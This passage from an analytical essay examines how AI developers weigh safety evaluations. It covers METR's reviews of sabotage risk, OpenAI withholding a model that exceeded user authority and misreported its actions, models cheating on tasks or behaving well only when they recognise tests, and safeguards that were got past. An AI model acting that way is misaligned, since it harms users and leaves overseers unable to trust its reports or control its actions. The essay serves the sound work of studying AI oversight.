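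Suppose a panel thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and will refuse release if the chance is above 5%. Suppose also that if the model does have the ability, there is an 80% chance that somebody will discover this within three months of release. After three quiet months, the chance falls to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022

A reviewer looking back could agree that the risk is low. The panel would still have been right to refuse, because the chance was 10% when it decided. If it had released the model in the hope of good news, it would have put the public at risk.

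Months without incidents are also weaker evidence against harm that is slow or hidden. If there were only a 20% chance of discovering the ability within three months, three months without an incident would lower the figure only from 10% to about 8%. This limitation applies to sabotage, since a successful saboteur would leave little to report.

Some of METR's evidence could have arrived earlier. An evaluator can run its own tests before release if the company provides the model in time. A company can also release a model to a few customers first, much as a hospital can allow a patient escorted visits before discharging him. Both would give the panel some evidence, though how a model behaves with a few selected customers may be a poor guide to how it behaves with everyone else.

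### What a vote of "agrees" would hide

| Review | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees | Rigorous enough overall, with some overconfident claims |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Several weak claims, and less confidence without weeks of public use |
| May 2026, automated research | Agrees | Inadequate, and METR would probably disagree on this evidence alone |

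A company that only counted votes would record three agreements and miss that METR's support in May depended on evidence Anthropic had not put forward. If the next model were stronger and Anthropic defended it with a similar survey, METR would have no months of public use to rely on and might well disagree. This possibility is fairly obvious from the objections but hard to see from the three verdicts alone.

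METR's agreement is also only partly independent. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes outsiders who produce facts from those who analyse facts supplied by the company. METR did some of both, but it relied on Anthropic for much of its information and could not always verify it. A false statement by Anthropic could therefore have misled them both, just as an error in the earlier report could have misled evaluators A and B. METR tried a different approach in a pilot exercise that began in February 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contained its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

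Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the May review. It made no deletions, and a veto would have been noticeable because METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way. But three published agreements are still slightly weaker evidence than they would be if METR could have published a disagreement without permission. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to removing sensitive information.

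An external review also depends on someone requesting it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the August 2026 report but had not done so.

### A standard for reporting dissent

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what AI developers should disclose about their tests. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but much of it would also apply to other risks. The standard does not measure the quality of the tests themselves.

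One criterion is whether the developer describes "any notable disagreements over results interpretation". Another is whether the developer states how long people had to interpret the results before the model went into use. The two are related because people who have two days to read the results may not have time to discover that they disagree.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first criterion with an invented case in which three of eight team members dissent and an outside panel splits two to one. If the developer reported only that its team and the panel had reached the same conclusion, that would be true of the majorities but quite misleading. Reporting the split lets readers see that the question was close.

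However, the number of experts on each side is not enough to judge how much weight a dissent deserves. The three dissenters' objection may deserve more weight than the other five opinions if they are the team's only biologists, but it deserves less if all three relied on one faulty test. A useful disclosure would give the reasons for the dissent and explain why the majority was not persuaded, just as an English tribunal must explain why it rejects an expert's opinion.

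Some developers report dissent, but nobody seems to have checked systematically how many follow this criterion. Anthropic's record is mixed. It published two critical reviews in 2025 and disclosed, in the technical document that accompanied Opus 4.6, that five employees had initially given higher answers. But its risk report then said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. A developer that keeps asking dissenters to reconsider may have no disagreement left to disclose, so the criterion would work better if it required developers to disclose the first answers as well as the final ones.

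### When adverse tests prevailed

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's own tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explained that the model had become less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence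 and obedience to limits.

The model had become more persistent but less likely to stay within its authority, so the results conflicted even if the evaluators did not. Averaging all the test scores could have let the gain in persistence offset the loss of control. OpenAI instead required the model to stay within its authority, whatever its other strengths. That approach is better when one failure can cause serious harm, and especially here, because a persistent model that exceeds its authority may do more damage than one that gives up.

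Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, because OpenAI did not publish a threshold for these behaviours and it is unclear whether anyone inside the company argued for release. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. In the same piece, Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision and said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Jackson (2026) made much the same argument in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

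The case shows that adverse tests can stop a release when a company's own staff run them and management accepts the results. It is weak evidence of what would happen if outside evaluators objected and management did not. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Simulated attacks harm nobody, and the finding doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to release the model, but OpenAI's caution about one version was no guarantee about another.

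By the start of December, the testing company Gray Swan had assessed a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had the lowest rate of cheating on its assigned tasks among those tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. That is encouraging, but Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause. The new version would need to stay within its authority in situations its developers had not used to train or test it.

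### Staff and executives divided over unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, describes a disagreement inside both companies. Its sources are more than two dozen unnamed people and statements from the companies.

| Unnamed sources | On the record |
|---|---|
| Many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released | An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases |
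| Some want to keep such models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones | An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" |
| Employees fear that executives will put profit first, and several think executives are out of touch with the risks | Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in training |

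Readers cannot check whether an unnamed source worked on the models, has a grievance or heard the story from a colleague. Two dozen people who talk to each other every day may also hold far fewer than two dozen independent opinions. And "many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of them. These are reasons to discount what the article implies about how widespread the fear is, but not to ignore the article, because employees may risk their jobs by speaking openly and few other people have seen the models.

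The companies' statements are easier to attribute, but the companies have a great deal of money at stake. In the two quoted statements, they do not deny that employees are worried. Anthropic's alignment lead had also written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", so at least some of the evidence of concern does not come from anonymous sources. Anthropic announced its pause on general releases six days after the article appeared. This fits the sources' account but doesn't prove their claims about executives' motives.

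Keeping a model inside the company, as a compromise between release and refusal, would leave some risks in place, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. It would also deprive reviewers of the months of public use that METR relied on, leaving the company's own staff as almost the only people who could notice a problem.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often companies respond to outside evaluators in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study that the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

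- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced AI models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.
- The researchers judged 179 of the findings by criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.
- For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

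A company counted as having responded only if it described a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly would count as not having responded, even if it had a decent reason for silence, such as not wanting to advertise a weakness before every customer had the fix.

The 86% figure is therefore not the share of warnings that companies ignored. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share left unfixed would be 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. The definition also seems to leave out a company that considers a finding, rejects it and gives good reasons, as courts allow decision-makers to do with an expert's opinion.

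Even so, the result is troubling, because when a company doesn't respond, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem, rejected the finding for a good reason or never read it. In *Ashworth*, the tribunal's failure to mention the doctors it disagreed with was enough for the court to quash its decision. AI companies have no general duty to address findings they reject. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those in industries such as drugs and transport.

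### Good and bad reasons to discount an AI evaluator

A company that wants to reject an unwelcome evaluation can nearly always find a weakness in it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous and less certain. But these limits matter much more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one.

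Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. An evaluator with full access would detect it 90% of the time, and one with limited access 50% of the time. Each would wrongly flag 5% of harmless models.

| Evaluator's access | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an adverse result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3% | 82% |
| Limited | 12% | 71% |

Limited access raises the danger remaining after the clean result from 3% to 12%, but barely weakens the adverse result. A company should therefore be slow to dismiss a warning because the evaluator had only four days, and quicker to doubt an evaluator who found nothing in that time. It should be even slower to dismiss the warning if it set the time limit itself, because otherwise it could discredit any critic by restricting access.

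This objection applies to the evaluators that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could choose which of its staff Apollo Research would speak to, and could withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce could use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance. Apollo was to have four months, far more than most evaluators get, so lack of time would be a poor reason to discount its work. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers may reasonably discount the article's tone because of this, but they can check the terms of access against the announcements.

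Having too few tests may weaken only some of a report's findings. In covert tests in 2026, investigators for the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four widely used AI systems. The office accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the systems, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The tests are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the companies. But the small sample is no reason to discount the finding that the safeguards can fail, because one success is enough to show that.

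Models that recognise tests pose a different problem, because they can mislead every evaluator at once. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, clean results from ten organisations may add little to a clean result from one. This is a reason to give less weight to all the clean results, but not to prefer one evaluator to another. Test recognition can occasionally weaken an adverse result too, if the model treated an obviously artificial scenario as a game. METR has suggested that developers measure how well a model can tell tests from real use, which would help a decision-maker judge how much to discount the results.

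Commercial ties are a good reason for caution if they could have affected the result. An evaluator that depends on a company for early access has a motive to be lenient, so a harsh report from it is, if anything, more credible. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, but it has developed safety tests jointly with Nvidia. That connection was hardly a reason to doubt its report that Nvidia's models were among the worst in some of its tests, though a result favourable to Nvidia would have needed a closer look.

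*why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay, goes further and argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies at all. It also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. The second argument has some force where a company may release a model unless an evaluator finds a danger, because every limit on the evaluator then favours release. If the company had to show that the model was safe, the same limits would count against it. The fault would then lie in the decision rule rather than the evaluations, which a regulator would still need.

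Lack of a track record is the weakest of these reasons for discounting one evaluator relative to another, because nobody has a long record of forecasting AI catastrophes. METR has agreed that the risk was very low for three models. Even if the true risk from each had been 10%, there would still have been a 73% chance that none of them caused a catastrophe. A few years without a catastrophe will therefore not be enough to show whether METR, Anthropic or their critics are well calibrated.

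Evaluators and companies can build a track record on smaller questions, though. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about what its models would be able to do, and complained in March 2026 that Anthropic was still making too few predictions that could be proved wrong. STREAM also asks developers to predict near-term performance and to state what results would change their conclusions. If an evaluator had correctly forecast what a company's last five models could do, a decision-maker would have some reason to listen to her when she disagreed with the company about the sixth, although she might still be wrong about a catastrophe.
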